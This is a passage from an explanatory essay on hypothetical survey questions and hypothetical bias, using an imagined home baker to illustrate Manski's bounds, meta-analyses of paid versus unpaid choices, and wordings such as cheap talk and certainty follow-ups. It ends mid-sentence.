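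Suppose someone asks 1,000 home bakers whether they would still bake if bread were free, and 700 say yes. Each of the 700 has at least a 50% chance of baking, so between 350 and 700 of them should do so. Each of the 300 who say no has at most a 50% chance, which adds between 0 and 150. The total lies between 350 and 850. The 70% who say yes are therefore compatible with anything from 35% to 85% who bake. If q is the share who say yes, then

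q / 2 ≤ share who act ≤ (1 + q) / 2

The gap between the bounds is always one half. Asking a million bakers would not narrow it, because a yes-or-no answer leaves out how sure the person is. In the terms of the last section, such answers do not identify the share who will act. The share who act would have to equal the share who say yes only if nothing unforeseen could affect anyone's decision.

The cutoff matters too. If people say yes whenever they see at least a 30% chance, then by the same reasoning the share who act is between 21% and 79%. Some surveys add the option "uncertain", which helps if everyone uses it for the same range of probabilities and the researcher knows that range. Manski doubts that researchers usually know it. *Comparing Predictions and Outcomes*, by Das, Dominitz and van Soest, extends his approach to questions with several ordered answers, such as whether a household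 expects its income to fall, stay the same or rise.

The bounds also assume that people's luck is largely independent. If one bakery supplies the free bread to all 1,000 homes and its oven fails, nearly everyone will go back to baking at the same time. The share who bake could then fall outside the bounds even though nobody misjudged their chances.

The bounds describe the best case, so real answers can fall outside them. In the autumn of 1973 researchers asked thousands of young Americans from the high-school class of 1972 what they expected to be doing in October 1974, and later asked what they had done. Among men who expected to be working, 80% were, compared with 42% of men who did not expect to be. Both figures are within the bounds. But of the 1,929 men who expected to be taking vocational or technical courses, only 16% were, when the best case requires at least half. In the fertility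 survey, women's answers about whether they would have another child were within the bounds, but their answers about when were not. Of those who intended to have one within two years, 41% did. Manski thought chance was an unlikely explanation for the failures in the 1973 survey, and he could think of no obvious event that would have kept so many people out of vocational courses, but he deliberately offered no theory.

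### Asking for a chance

A yes doesn't show how sure someone is, so a survey can instead ask people for the chance that they would act. Under Manski's assumptions, the average of the reported chances equals the expected share of people who would act.

Asking people only which candidate they would vote for doesn't show how likely they think they are to vote for that candidate. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) describes a poll on the 2000 American presidential election in which 50 people named the candidate they would vote for if the election were held that day and also gave the chance that they would vote for each one. Thirty-three gave their candidate a 100% chance, but five gave theirs 50% or less.

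Researchers can use reported chances to predict the effect of a change without knowing how people decide. Manski describes a survey that asked Americans aged 50 to 64 how likely they were to buy an optional part of Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and how likely they were to work full-time at 66. It asked both questions twice, once with the monthly premium at about $45 and once with it doubled. The difference between the two sets of answers is a forecast of the higher premium's effect. The forecast depends on the answers being accurate on average, because averaging cancels individual errors but not a shared bias. In another part of the same survey programme, people's average estimate of their chance of being without health insurance a year later was close to the actual rate, but they put the risk of a burglary at 16–17% when the true rate was 3–5%.

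Many people round percentages to the nearest 5 or 10, and some say "50%" when they mean that they have no idea. Manski suggests letting people give a range, so that Rosa could answer "30 to 70%" if she is unsure and keep "50%" for when she thinks both outcomes are equally likely. Long lists of such questions may also tire people, and some surveys have given each person up to 42 scenarios. In *Just Ask Them Twice*, Méango and Girsberger (2023) prove that two scenarios per person are enough to find out how strongly a population values some feature of an option and how much people differ, if the researcher assigns the scenarios at random. This result describes the group, so an observer who cares only about Rosa still needs enough answers from her.

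Turning a percentage into a measure of how much Rosa values baking takes a further assumption. The standard method, which Blass and colleagues introduced, uses the formula

log [ P / (1 − P) ] = u / σ

where P is the chance she reports, u is the advantage of baking over stopping as far as she can judge it now, and σ measures how much she might still learn before she acts. An answer of 70% gives 0.85, so baking is ahead by 0.85 times σ. The formula assumes that what she might learn follows a particular bell-shaped distribution. Méango (2025), in *Is the distribution of resolvable uncertainty Type I extreme value?*, tested this on four surveys, about jobs, moving house and going to university, and rejected it in all four. In the one where he checked the consequences, dropping the assumption changed the estimates of what students would pay for features of a job by enough to matter. A researcher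 who only averages the percentages to predict behaviour doesn't need the formula.

### What the question leaves out

Reported chances are most useful when a question leaves out details that could affect the choice, as every question does. In her 1999 commentary on Manski's work, the psychologist Elke Weber notes that any scenario a researcher writes is inevitably incomplete because real decisions have such rich contexts. Manski (1999), in *Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios*, asks how much one could learn from ideal respondents, who know that their choice may depend on things the question omits and who answer coherently and honestly. Real people can do no better, so his analysis sets an upper limit on what their answers can predict.

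Even ideal respondents can give the same answer for opposite reasons. Suppose Rosa bakes only to eat and would keep baking only if the free bread were bad. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it will be bad, so she reports a 70% chance of baking. Now suppose instead that Rosa loves baking and expects the free bread to be good, but sees a 30% chance that a new job will leave her no time to bake. She also reports 70%, so an observer can't tell from her answer which motive she has.

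Real choices have this defect too. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and many economists took this as evidence that they care about fairness. Manski (2004) considers six imaginary proposers, one for each combination of two motives and three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. Four of the six offer half, but two of those four want only to maximise their own money and offer half to avoid refusal.

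Asking about beliefs as well solves this problem. A proposer who offers half, despite saying that a quarter would almost certainly be accepted, is probably not just trying to avoid refusal. Similarly, the observer could ask Rosa how likely the free bread is to be good. The first Rosa would say 30% and the second would give a much higher number, so the observer could tell them apart.

The observer could also specify the bread's quality by adding "assume that the bread is as good as yours" to the question. The first Rosa's answer should then fall to zero. But each added detail may lead her to infer others, which Méango calls the fill-in problem. In Méango and Girsberger's example, a job-seeker sees the wages for a public-sector job and a private-sector job and has to guess everything else about them. If the private wage goes up and she infers that the hours must be longer, her new answer reflects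 both her taste for money and her belief about the hours, and nobody can tell how much each contributes. Méango and Girsberger's methods assume that respondents change only what the question changes, and survey designers usually instruct respondents to do this.

People may also guess why an imagined situation came about, and the guess can affect their answers. When Dominitz and Manski asked students in Wisconsin what they would earn with and without a college degree, they avoided giving any reason why a student might have stopped at high school. A student told to imagine having chosen to stop might have pictured herself as less ambitious, and therefore earning less. Manski admits they were not certain the wording worked. Rosa might take "suppose a charity brought you bread every morning" to mean that she had lost her job, and answer as a poorer woman with more time to bake.

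Whether to remove such inferences depends on what the observer wants to know. Rosa's guesses about the bread and its source belong in her answer if the observer wants to predict what she will do when a charity really does start delivering, as long as those guesses are roughly right. But they make it harder to tell whether she values baking for itself.

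## Experiments comparing paid and unpaid choices

Rosa's answer could be wrong for several reasons. The easiest to study on its own is that she has nothing at stake, because an experimenter can add or remove consequences without changing the question. Economists have compared answers with and without consequences since 1972, and the consequences have nearly always been money.

In the usual design, one group of people chooses between goods, or names the most they would pay for one, and has to go through with it. A second group answers the same question but neither pays nor receives anything. If people are assigned to the groups at random, any systematic difference between their answers comes from the payment. Carrying out every choice would be expensive, so experimenters often let the paying group make several choices and then carry out one drawn at random. Other experimenters ask the same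 people both versions of the question. This avoids comparing different people, but someone who has just said she would pay £5 may then pay it to look consistent.

In a yogurt experiment by Fang and colleagues (2021), participants chose an ordinary strawberry yogurt, a light one or neither, four times at different prices. Two groups chose from nutrition labels and two in a virtual-reality supermarket, and in each setting one group had real stakes and the other did not. A fifth group chose from photographs, without real stakes. Fitzgerald (2026) re-analysed this experiment and two others in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*. In Fitzgerald's 2024 working paper, participants with nothing at stake were 18 percentage points more likely to choose a yogurt than those with real stakes, with a margin of error of about 8 points.

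### How large the gap is

Researchers usually express the gap for prices as a ratio, dividing the average amount people say they would pay by the average amount they actually pay. A ratio of 1 means no bias. Several meta-analyses have pooled these ratios across studies. An early one by List and Gallet (2001) covered 29 studies. Murphy, Allen and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, applied stricter rules for including studies. Atozou, Tamini and colleagues (2020), in *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias*, assembled a larger collection, and Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, looked only at things people buy for themselves.

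| Meta-analysis | Studies | Comparisons | Mean ratio | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List and Gallet | 29 | 58 in the regressions | about 3 | – |
| Murphy and colleagues | 28 | 83 | 2.60 | 1.35 |
| Atozou and colleagues | 87 | 462 | 2.11 | 1.41 |
| Schmidt and Bijmolt | 77 | 115 | 1.21 | – |

Estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay range from a fifth to a factor of three. Much of the disagreement is about how to summarise very uneven data. In Murphy and colleagues' collection, the ratios of hypothetical to actual payments run from 0.76 to 25. The ten largest average 10.3 and the other 73 average 1.54, so the mean is 2.60 although the median is 1.35. Murphy and colleagues could not find what the ten had in common, and they warned against dismissing them as outliers. A new hypothetical question will therefore probably produce a modest overstatement, but it could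 produce an enormous one.

List and Gallet's data also had extreme values. Two ratios, both from a single study of willingness to accept (the least a person would take to give something up), were at least 17 times the average of the others. That study also used different procedures for the real and hypothetical amounts, which may explain part of the gap. Murphy and colleagues kept only comparisons of willingness to pay, in money, that used the same procedure for both amounts. Of 59 studies that reported both real and hypothetical values, 28 qualified.

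The measured gap also depends on how comparisons are counted. One study in Murphy and colleagues' collection supplied 17 of the 83 comparisons and was among the few to find no gap. When they averaged similar comparisons within each study, the mean rose from 2.60 to 3.26 and the median from 1.35 to 1.50.

The collections also contain different mixtures of questions. Of Atozou and colleagues' 462 comparisons, 171 used a technique for reducing the bias, such as a warning about it (the next section covers these). The mean ratio in those comparisons was 1.42 and the median 1.08, compared with 2.52 and 1.58 in the rest, which is close to what Murphy and colleagues found. Schmidt and Bijmolt's low average is probably due partly to their restriction to consumer goods and partly to their statistical method. They used a measure called the response ratio, which meta-analysts usually average on a logarithmic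 scale, where a ratio of 25 affects the average much less.

For an ordinary unpaid question about price, with no special wording, an overstatement of between 20% and 60% is a reasonable first guess.

### What makes the gap larger

Meta-analyses disagree about whether people exaggerate more about public goods, such as a cleaner lake, than about private goods, such as a steak. Economists long expected them to, and List and Gallet found that they did. So did Penn and Hu (2018) in the largest of these meta-analyses, which covered 132 studies and 908 comparisons. But Foster and Burrows (2017) found more bias for private goods, and Murphy and colleagues' result depended on which other variables they included. In Atozou and colleagues' data, the medians are nearly identical, at 1.41 for private goods and 1.39 for public ones.

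Whether a good has a moral aspect may matter more than who benefits from it. Haghani and colleagues describe two experiments by Johansson-Stenman and Svedsäter in which people exaggerated what they would give to a wildlife campaign but not what they would pay for a voucher. The experimenters attributed this to the wish to look good. If they are right, asking "would you still volunteer if nobody thanked you?" should produce more exaggeration than asking about bread. The experimenters added that the same motive may also inflate real donations, in which case paid choices are not a perfect standard.

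Studies disagree about how the form of the question affects bias. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose between options than when they named a price, and Penn and Hu also found less in choice experiments. Schmidt and Bijmolt found the reverse for consumer goods, where methods that infer a price from choices overstated it more than asking directly. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias when the same people answered both the paid and unpaid versions, while Murphy and colleagues found less. So neither the form of the question nor the use of the same people for both versions reliably indicates how much to correct a study's answers.

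People seem to overstate what they would pay by a larger ratio when the amounts are larger. In Murphy and colleagues' simplest model, people who say they would pay about $7 actually pay about $4, a ratio of 1.84, and people who say about $27 pay about $10, a ratio of 2.59. Schmidt and Bijmolt also found more bias for expensive products. Some of this pattern would appear even if the price made no difference, because any study whose participants exaggerated a lot will have both a high stated value and a high ratio.

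How much people overstate also varies from person to person. Brown and Taylor (2000) found that men overstated the value of a public good three times as much as women did. Applying one correction factor to everyone would therefore leave some answers too high and push others too low.

### The spread of the answers

Unpaid answers can differ from paid ones in how much they vary as well as in their average. In an addendum to Murphy and colleagues' meta-analysis, Stefani, Scarpa and Lombardi (2014) used 71 comparisons from 25 studies and divided the standard deviation of the real values by that of the hypothetical ones. For the amounts people would pay, the ratio averaged 0.58, so real payments varied considerably less than hypothetical ones.

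Unpaid answers may be more spread out because people overstate what they would pay, rather than because they answer at random. If three people would really pay £2, £3 and £4 for a loaf, and each says double, their answers of £4, £6 and £8 are twice as spread out, so the ratio of paid to unpaid spread is 0.5. Something like this seems to have happened in the data. The more the unpaid average exceeded the paid one, the more the unpaid spread exceeded the paid spread, with a correlation of 0.81.

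To separate noise from real differences between people, one can split the variance of the amounts in two:

Var(amount) = Var(part explained by people's characteristics) + Var(unexplained part)

Stefani and colleagues found an average ratio of 0.90 for the unexplained part alone, and this ratio showed no clear relation to the size of the bias. The average is imprecise because it comes from only 16 comparisons, but it suggests that careless answering does not account for most of the difference in spread. This is relevant to the scale parameter, which measures how strongly answers respond to real differences in what people want, relative to noise. A later section explains how to use this parameter when combining answers with observed behaviour.

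Older reviews give more support to the idea that payment reduces noise. Fitzgerald cites Smith and Walker's 1993 survey of 31 studies, in nearly all of which real stakes brought results closer to what economic theory predicted. He also points out that researchers have measured noise in different ways and have rarely reported whether a change in it could be due to chance.

Unpaid answers are sometimes more uniform than paid ones. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, asked 1,195 people in Britain to divide £1 between themselves and a stranger. The unpaid answers clustered more tightly around an equal split, which is an obvious answer when no money is at stake. The researchers had expected imaginary money to produce erratic answers.

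The spread of yes-or-no choices should be considered separately because it depends only on the share of people who say yes. In the yogurt experiment, the standard deviation of the decision to buy was 0.16 lower without real stakes. If the share who buy rises from 73% to 91%, for example, the standard deviation falls from 0.44 to 0.29, whether or not people think harder.

### Choosing between options

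Many surveys use choice experiments rather than asking people to name a price. Participants choose repeatedly between options that differ in several ways, such as two steaks of different quality and price, and the researcher infers from these choices how much each feature matters. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 57 articles that compared such choices with more realistic ones, and the results varied greatly by field.

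Seven of the ten health studies found little or no gap. Most of these compared people's answers with what the same people, or their doctors, did about medicines, vaccinations or screening. The surveys did especially well on sensitivity, which is the share of people who took up a treatment who had said they would. Rosa's invented numbers have a similar pattern, since nearly everyone who loves baking says yes and the errors are mostly among the others.

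Eleven of the 18 consumer studies, mainly about food, found strong evidence of bias. Environmental studies gave mixed results. Only two of the 14 transport studies found no significant gap. Both were about which route pedestrians would take in an evacuation and did not involve money.

The bias often affects whether people say they would buy something, but not which features they prefer. Lusk and Schroeder (2004) found that unpaid participants overstated how likely they were to buy a steak, and therefore how much they would pay in total, but were fairly accurate about how much more they would pay for a better steak. An experiment on salmon had the same result. Ready and colleagues (2010) asked for donations to restore land after wildfires, and three times as many people agreed to give when the money was imaginary. "Would you still bake?" is a question about whether to take part at all, so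 the answer is more vulnerable to this bias. Rosa's answer would probably be more trustworthy if someone asked her to assume she was baking and choose between kneading by hand and using a machine.

People can also choose for different reasons when a choice is hypothetical. In a food experiment by Aoki and colleagues (2010), information about taste had more influence when people had to buy and eat the product, and information about health risks had more influence when they did not. Similarly, when Rosa imagines her mornings, she may give too much weight to considerations that sound sensible and too little to the smell of the bread, which could mislead someone trying to learn her motives.

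### When people understate

In nearly all the results so far, people said they would spend more than they did. Studies of travel time have often found the opposite. Brownstone and colleagues (2003) compared drivers' survey answers with their behaviour on an American road with a congestion charge, and found that drivers valued saving time substantially more in their actual choices than in their answers. A Danish road-pricing experiment had largely the same result.

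Krčál and colleagues (2019) reproduced the effect in a laboratory. Their participants made choices about money and unexpected waiting, in two versions that differed only in whether the waiting and the money were real. They valued avoiding a wait only 70% as much when the wait was imaginary. In Australia, however, Li and colleagues (2018) found that survey answers about private cars were close to real behaviour, but that people overstated how much they valued saving time on public transport.

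The laboratory result matters for Rosa because the burden of baking is more about time and discomfort than money. If an imaginary wait seems less tedious than a real one, an imaginary six o'clock alarm may seem less unpleasant too. She would then underestimate the burden of baking and be too ready to say she would carry on.

### Where payment makes little difference

Time preference is the best-known case in which unpaid answers resemble paid ones. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose between, say, £10 today and £12 next month. A call for papers in the journal *Experimental Economics* quotes a 2022 meta-analysis in which Matousek, Havranek and Irsova concluded that measured impatience does not differ systematically between real and hypothetical rewards.

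Researchers choose whether to pay participants, which weakens comparisons between experiments. Fitzgerald notes that economists pay more often than psychologists and may recruit different students, so a difference in participants could hide an effect of payment or be mistaken for one. But Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2023) compared paid and unpaid conditions directly and also found no significant difference in either the average or the spread. Hackethal and colleagues (2023) found no significant difference in how many risky options people chose.

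These tasks may be easier to answer accurately because no answer is especially flattering and people have no chance to say they would buy something they wouldn't. They are also choices between two options, like the comparisons between steaks. But they are not typical of experiments. In a 1999 review by Camerer and Hogarth, 26 of 36 studies found that removing real stakes changed the typical result on at least one measure.

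An experiment can also find no difference because the stakes are too small. When Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat asked people to divide £1, paid and unpaid participants were about equally generous. When they repeated the experiment with £5 and 308 people, those who were certain to be paid were more selfish than at £1, while the others hardly changed. People may not have treated the decision as real when only £1 was at stake.

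Another possible reason is that participants misunderstand the instructions. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the same researchers checked whether participants knew they would not receive the money. Only about 30% knew this when the instructions called the payment hypothetical, and 10% when they described an imaginary situation. The amount people gave was more closely related to their beliefs about payment than to the instructions they read. If many participants in "unpaid" groups think they might be paid, experiments will tend to underestimate the effect of having nothing at stake.

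### From prices to early mornings

None of these ratios shows how much to reduce Rosa's stated chance of baking. Dividing by 1.35 can correct a stated price of £10 but not a yes-or-no answer. Her exaggeration matters only if it is large enough to change her answer.

Suppose Rosa gets 4 from the pleasure of kneading and loses 6 to the early start and the washing-up. She would stop baking if bread were free. If she overstates her pleasure by 35%, she counts it as 5.4, which is still less than 6, so she correctly says that she would stop. But if the burden also feels only 70% as heavy when she imagines it, she counts it as 4.2 and wrongly says that she would continue. With both errors, anyone whose true pleasure is between about half the burden and all of it will make the same mistake. Bakers whose pleasure is above or below that range will still answer correctly. The two percentages come from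 unrelated experiments, so the example shows how the errors combine but does not estimate their size for baking.

An observer may care less about how often Rosa would bake than about how much difference free bread would make. Fitzgerald shows that these two quantities can have different biases. His model is

Y = α + β₁D + β₂S + β₃DS

For Rosa, Y is the number of mornings a week she bakes, D is 1 if bread is free and 0 if not, and S is 1 for a hypothetical answer and 0 for real behaviour. Free bread changes her actual baking by β₁ mornings a week. When bread is not free, her answers overstate her baking by β₂, and β₃ is the error in the effect of free bread that her answers imply.

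Suppose Rosa bakes on five mornings a week. She predicts that next month she will bake on six mornings a week, or four with free bread. The difference between her predictions suggests that free bread would reduce her baking by two mornings, from five to three. This estimate is right if β₃ is zero, meaning that she exaggerates equally in both cases. Comparing her prediction of four with her actual five would suggest a reduction of only one morning, because the prediction is inflated and the record is accurate. Comparing the two predictions requires only one extra question.

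It is unclear whether β₃ is usually close to zero. In the yogurt experiment, shopping in virtual reality had a similar effect on buying with and without real stakes. The estimated difference was 5 percentage points, but the data are compatible with anything from about −11 to +21. Fitzgerald also re-analysed an experiment by Ceccato and colleagues (2018), in which people divided €5 with a stranger. Participants gave away about 9 percentage points more when the money was imaginary. The experimenters also varied whether the money started in the participant's envelope or the stranger's, and the effect of this was about 10 points lower without real stakes. That estimate is imprecise too, but it shows that an error in the effect can be as large as the error in the level and go in the opposite direction.

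*Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) studies the same problem outside the laboratory. A nudge is a small change in how people encounter a choice, such as a reminder, that leaves their options open. The study compared the results of five field experiments on nudges with people's answers to imaginary scenarios, written in four styles for each experiment. The answers gave some guidance about the direction of the real effects but were unreliable about their size. This is moderately encouraging for an observer who only wants to know whether free bread would make Rosa bake less.

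Very little of this research concerns persistence in an activity. One exception, *Real incentives really matter*, compares real with hypothetical pay for effort. Higher fixed pay made people work harder and respond more to hypothetical incentives. Hypothetical rewards can therefore affect real work, but the response depends partly on how much fixed pay people receive.

Experiments on payment also leave out most of what could make Rosa's answer wrong. A participant who buys a yogurt does so minutes after reading the question, with the same information as someone who only imagines buying it. Only seven of the comparisons in Haghani and colleagues' review used behaviour researchers observed without interfering, while 39 used choices at least partly binding in an experiment, so the measured gap is mainly the effect of stakes. Rosa's answer about free bread could also become wrong over several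 months if she changes jobs or gets used to new circumstances.

In a study of how much consumers care about companies' social responsibility, Araña and León (2013) followed real market shares over time. Their survey predicted the shares very accurately in the first periods but could not reproduce later changes. An observer who buys Rosa the bread should therefore check her answer again in the third month, even if she kept her word in the first week.

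## Wordings tested for making answers more accurate

An observer who isn't ready to change the environment can still improve the question. Haghani and colleagues reviewed 56 tests of ten techniques for bringing imaginary choices closer to real ones. They concluded that most techniques help, but none works everywhere.

Only about half of the tests compared the answers with more realistic choices. In the rest, researchers assumed that people exaggerate and counted any fall in the answers as an improvement. With such a test, researchers cannot distinguish a correction from an overcorrection. If the answers do not fall, researchers also cannot know whether the technique failed or there was nothing to correct.

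### Warning people that others exaggerate

Economists call this technique cheap talk, a game theory term for communication that commits nobody to anything. Before asking the question, the researcher explains that people say yes more often when a choice is imaginary, suggests why, and asks for an answer as if the choice were real. The researcher might tell Rosa, "People often say they would carry on, and then don't, perhaps because it is easy to get up for an imaginary alarm. Please answer as if the deliveries began tomorrow." For the warning to work, Rosa has to notice that she is exaggerating and decide for herself how much to lower her answer.

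Cummings and Taylor introduced the technique in 1999, and it worked well for the four environmental goods they tested. Later results were less consistent. In the studies that Haghani and colleagues describe, a warning reduced exaggeration about one food product without removing it. In a field experiment with apples, most reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. Another experiment found that the warning worked only for people who thought the task was easy.

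*Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019) pooled 67 studies and found that warnings lower stated values by about 20% on average. A 20% cut would reduce an overstatement of 35%, the median in Murphy and colleagues' data, to 8%. It would also make accurate answers 20% too low, but Penn and Hu found that warnings have more effect when the real bias is larger, so accurate answers should fall by less.

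### Counting only confident yeses

With a certainty follow-up, the researcher asks the original question unchanged, then asks how sure the person is, and counts a yes only if the person is confident enough. The idea is that people compare what something is worth to them with what it costs, and hesitate when the two are close. A hesitant yes is more likely to become a no once the cost is real.

Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, tested a follow-up question about certainty on 181 people with diabetes in Kentucky. Interviewers offered each person a pharmacist's help in managing the disease, at $15, $40 or $80. For 91 people the offer was hypothetical, and anyone who said yes was then asked whether they were "probably sure" or "definitely sure" that they would buy it there and then. In this group,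 41 people (45%) said yes and 22 (24%) were definitely sure. The other 90 people could really buy the service, and 23 of them (26%) did. The pattern was nearly the same in a similar experiment with an asthma programme, where 38% said yes to the hypothetical offer, 14% were definitely sure, and about 13% of those with a real offer accepted it.

People who gave a hesitant yes were also less sensitive to price. In a fuller analysis of the diabetes data, a higher price clearly reduced the number of people who were definitely sure but had no clear effect on the number who were only probably sure.

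"No" answers seem to need less correction than "yes" answers. In three experiments that asked people a hypothetical question and then made them a real offer, none of the 212 people who said no to the question bought. Some may have refused the real offer to stay consistent with what they had just said.

Some follow-ups use a scale from 0 (very unsure) to 10 (very sure). From the answers and later decisions of 118 people who had said yes to chocolates, sunglasses or a cholesterol programme, Blomquist and colleagues estimated that

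P(buys, having said yes) = Φ(−4.635 + 0.530c + 1.869q)

where c is the person's certainty, q is the share of people who say yes at that price, and Φ converts a score into a probability using the normal distribution. At $80, 17% of people said yes to the diabetes service. The formula then gives a buyer's probability of about 84% for someone whose certainty is 10, 47% for an 8 and 5% for a 5. Nobody should apply these figures to baking, but they show how quickly a yes can lose its value as confidence falls.

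The main difficulty is choosing the cutoff. Many researchers count certainties of 8 or more, because this matched real donations in experiments by Champ and colleagues, including one on wind power. In the diabetes experiment, that rule would have counted 36% of people as buyers when 26% bought, though the sample was small enough that the gap could be due to chance. In Vossler and colleagues (2003), the best match came from also counting people who would "probably" pay. Choosing the cutoff therefore requires some data on real behaviour, which the question was meant to replace.

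Even so, certainty follow-ups have the best pooled results of any wording covered here. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, found that these follow-ups correct answers more effectively than warnings. Little, Broadbent and Berrens, in *Meta-Analysis of the Probability of Disparity between Actual and Hypothetical Valuation Responses*, analysed 220 comparisons of real and hypothetical answers by whether each had found a statistically significant gap. With other features of the studies held constant, a certainty correction lowered the probability of such a gap by about 68 percentage points and a warning by about 44.

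### Oaths and questions about other people

Some researchers ask people to swear on their honour that they will answer truthfully. They rely on a finding from social psychology that people who have made a promise tend to keep it. In the first such test, by Jacquemet and colleagues (2013), people under oath bid more sincerely in an imaginary auction than people bidding with real money. In a later experiment, people who had signed an oath were less likely to vote for a public project in an imaginary referendum.

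Oaths have done less well when people choose between options. Haghani and colleagues found four studies of this kind. An oath lowered what people would pay for insect-based food in one, but made no difference in the other three, which covered topics including travel and solar panels. Those three had no real choices for comparison, so there may have been no exaggeration to remove. The four results differ too much for an average to be useful. An oath might stop Rosa from flattering herself, but she could sincerely swear that she would keep baking and still be wrong about the early mornings.

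Another approach is to ask what other people would do: "Would a typical home baker still bake if good bread were free?" Rosa gains nothing by making a stranger look good, and she may base her prediction on her own inclinations. In an experiment by Klaiman and colleagues (2016), the values inferred from questions about other people were as low as 60% of those from direct questions. Menapace and Raffaelli (2020) compared both kinds of answer with purchases in a grocery shop and found that asking about others reduced the exaggeration but did not eliminate it.

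This technique suits groups better than individuals. If home bakers predict each other's behaviour well, the average of their predictions will be close to what home bakers as a whole would do. But Rosa may correctly predict that most people would stop and that she wouldn't.

Prelec's "Bayesian truth serum" (2004) uses predictions about others to reward honesty. Each person gives their own answer and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the group predicted. If people predict on average that 20% will say they would stop baking, and 30% do, then everyone who said "stop" gets a high score. Prelec proved that honesty is a person's best strategy if everyone else is honest too. In an early test by Barrage and Lee (2010), the method removed the bias for only one of the goods they studied. It also needs many respondents, so an observer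 who can only ask Rosa can't use it.

### When someone will act on the answer

Rosa has a reason to think carefully about her answer if her assistant will use it to decide what to order, but she may also have a reason to lie. Carson and Groves (2007) developed the theory of when people benefit from answering such questions truthfully.

A question is consequential if the person answering cares about the outcome and believes her answer may affect it. If the question involves a payment, she must also believe she will have to pay. If her answer can't affect anything, she loses nothing by giving a false one. In theory, even a small chance that her answer will have an effect gives her a reason to be truthful, but only if the format gives no advantage to lying.

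A vote on a single public project can meet this condition if everyone must pay when it passes. One person's vote matters only when it decides the result, and then she does best by voting for what she wants. Voluntary donations are different, because someone can say yes to get a project started and then refuse to give. A shopper can also say yes to a new product so that a company will launch it, and decide later whether to buy. If she thinks the company is setting the price, she may pretend to want the product less than she does.

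The evidence broadly supports the theory. Little and colleagues found that a significant gap was about 31 percentage points less likely in votes on public goods than in yes-or-no questions about private goods. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) also found less bias in consequential studies.

In *Reducing bias in preference elicitation for environmental public goods*, Brent, Gangadharan and colleagues studied whether people believe they will have to pay. They interviewed 981 homeowners in Melbourne and Sydney about local water projects. Some received between A$30.60 and A$53.10 and knew that the cost of one of their ten choices, drawn at random, would come out of that money. This had no clear effect on the sample as a whole, but it made low-income respondents 84% more sensitive to cost. The researchers calculated that doubts about payment had inflated this group's stated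 values by a factor of at least 1.72.

Merely telling people that their answers matter has had mixed results. In a study of renewable energy, willingness to pay rose with the strength of people's belief that the survey would influence policy and fell with the strength of their belief that they would have to pay. Stressing only the influence on policy could therefore make exaggeration worse.

Suppose Rosa values the work of baking at 3, after allowing for the effort, a loaf to eat at 5, and a spare loaf to give to her neighbour at 1. She now gets 8 each morning. With free bread she would still bake, and would get 9. Suppose also that her assistant orders bread only for people who would have to bake for themselves and would rather not. If she truthfully says she would keep baking, she gets no bread and stays at 8. If she says she would stop, she gets the bread and can go on baking, which gives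 her 9. The assistant then wrongly concludes that she bakes only to eat.

Rosa no longer gains by lying if the assistant acts on her answer. Suppose that when she says "I would stop", the assistant brings the bread but ends the flour deliveries. A false "I would stop" then leaves her with only the delivered loaf, worth 5, while the truth keeps her at 8. If Rosa instead wanted only bread and disliked the work, she would still do best by saying that she would stop. But this works only if Rosa can't easily buy her own flour. It also penalizes honest mistakes, because she loses her flour if she misjudges how much she would miss baking.

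The techniques that reduce exaggeration would not catch Rosa's lie. Asking people how certain they are helps researchers discard doubtful yeses, but Rosa said no. Warning her that people overstate how much they would carry on might even encourage her. Haghani and colleagues suggest that researchers could hide a survey's purpose from people who might answer strategically. They knew of no study that had tested this, and an assistant that orders Rosa's groceries couldn't hide its purpose for long.

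### When a correction goes too far

A technique that lowers every answer improves answers that were too high but makes accurate ones too low. In the diabetes experiment, counting only people who were definitely sure removed 19 of the 41 yeses. If 26% of a group said yes and 26% would really buy, a filter that removed the same proportion of yeses would predict that only 14% would buy.

The certainty filter may have overcorrected in Blomquist and colleagues' cholesterol experiment. They found no statistically significant exaggeration in the hypothetical answers, but the filter reduced the yeses from 32% to 26%. However, only 58 people answered the hypothetical question, so the experiment could have missed a small bias, and the filter may have been right to reduce the yeses. In their 2023 meta-analysis, Penn and Hu found strong evidence that certainty follow-ups can remove the bias completely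 or even overcorrect it.

Filtering can also throw away accurate answers. Suppose 100 bakers each have a 70% chance of continuing to bake, and each correctly says "yes, probably". About 70 will bake, but a researcher who counts only definite yeses will predict none. Berrens and colleagues (2002) instead treated a certainty score as a probability, so 7 out of 10 means 70%. If each baker gave a 7, this method would predict the right total, but it would be wrong if everyone were overconfident.

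Giving people more time to think can also make their answers less accurate. In several health studies, people who had time to think gave values up to about 40% lower, which researchers took as a sign that they were exaggerating less. Tilley and colleagues (2016) asked people how much money they would need to take part in a hygiene programme. People with time to think asked for less than people who answered at once. A comparison with real participation showed that both groups had asked for too little, so the extra time had increased the error.

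An observer should therefore have some reason to expect exaggeration before correcting for it. If Rosa is proud of her sourdough, that would be a reason. If she is instead embarrassed about how much she enjoys kneading, or hopes to get free bread by saying she would stop baking, lowering her stated chance of baking will make it less accurate.

### Three versions of Rosa's question

The bare version is: "If good bread came free every morning, would you still bake?"

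A better wording is "Suppose a loaf as good as yours came free every morning for a year. What is the chance, from 0 to 100%, that you would still be baking on most mornings after three months?"

A fully specified version might be:

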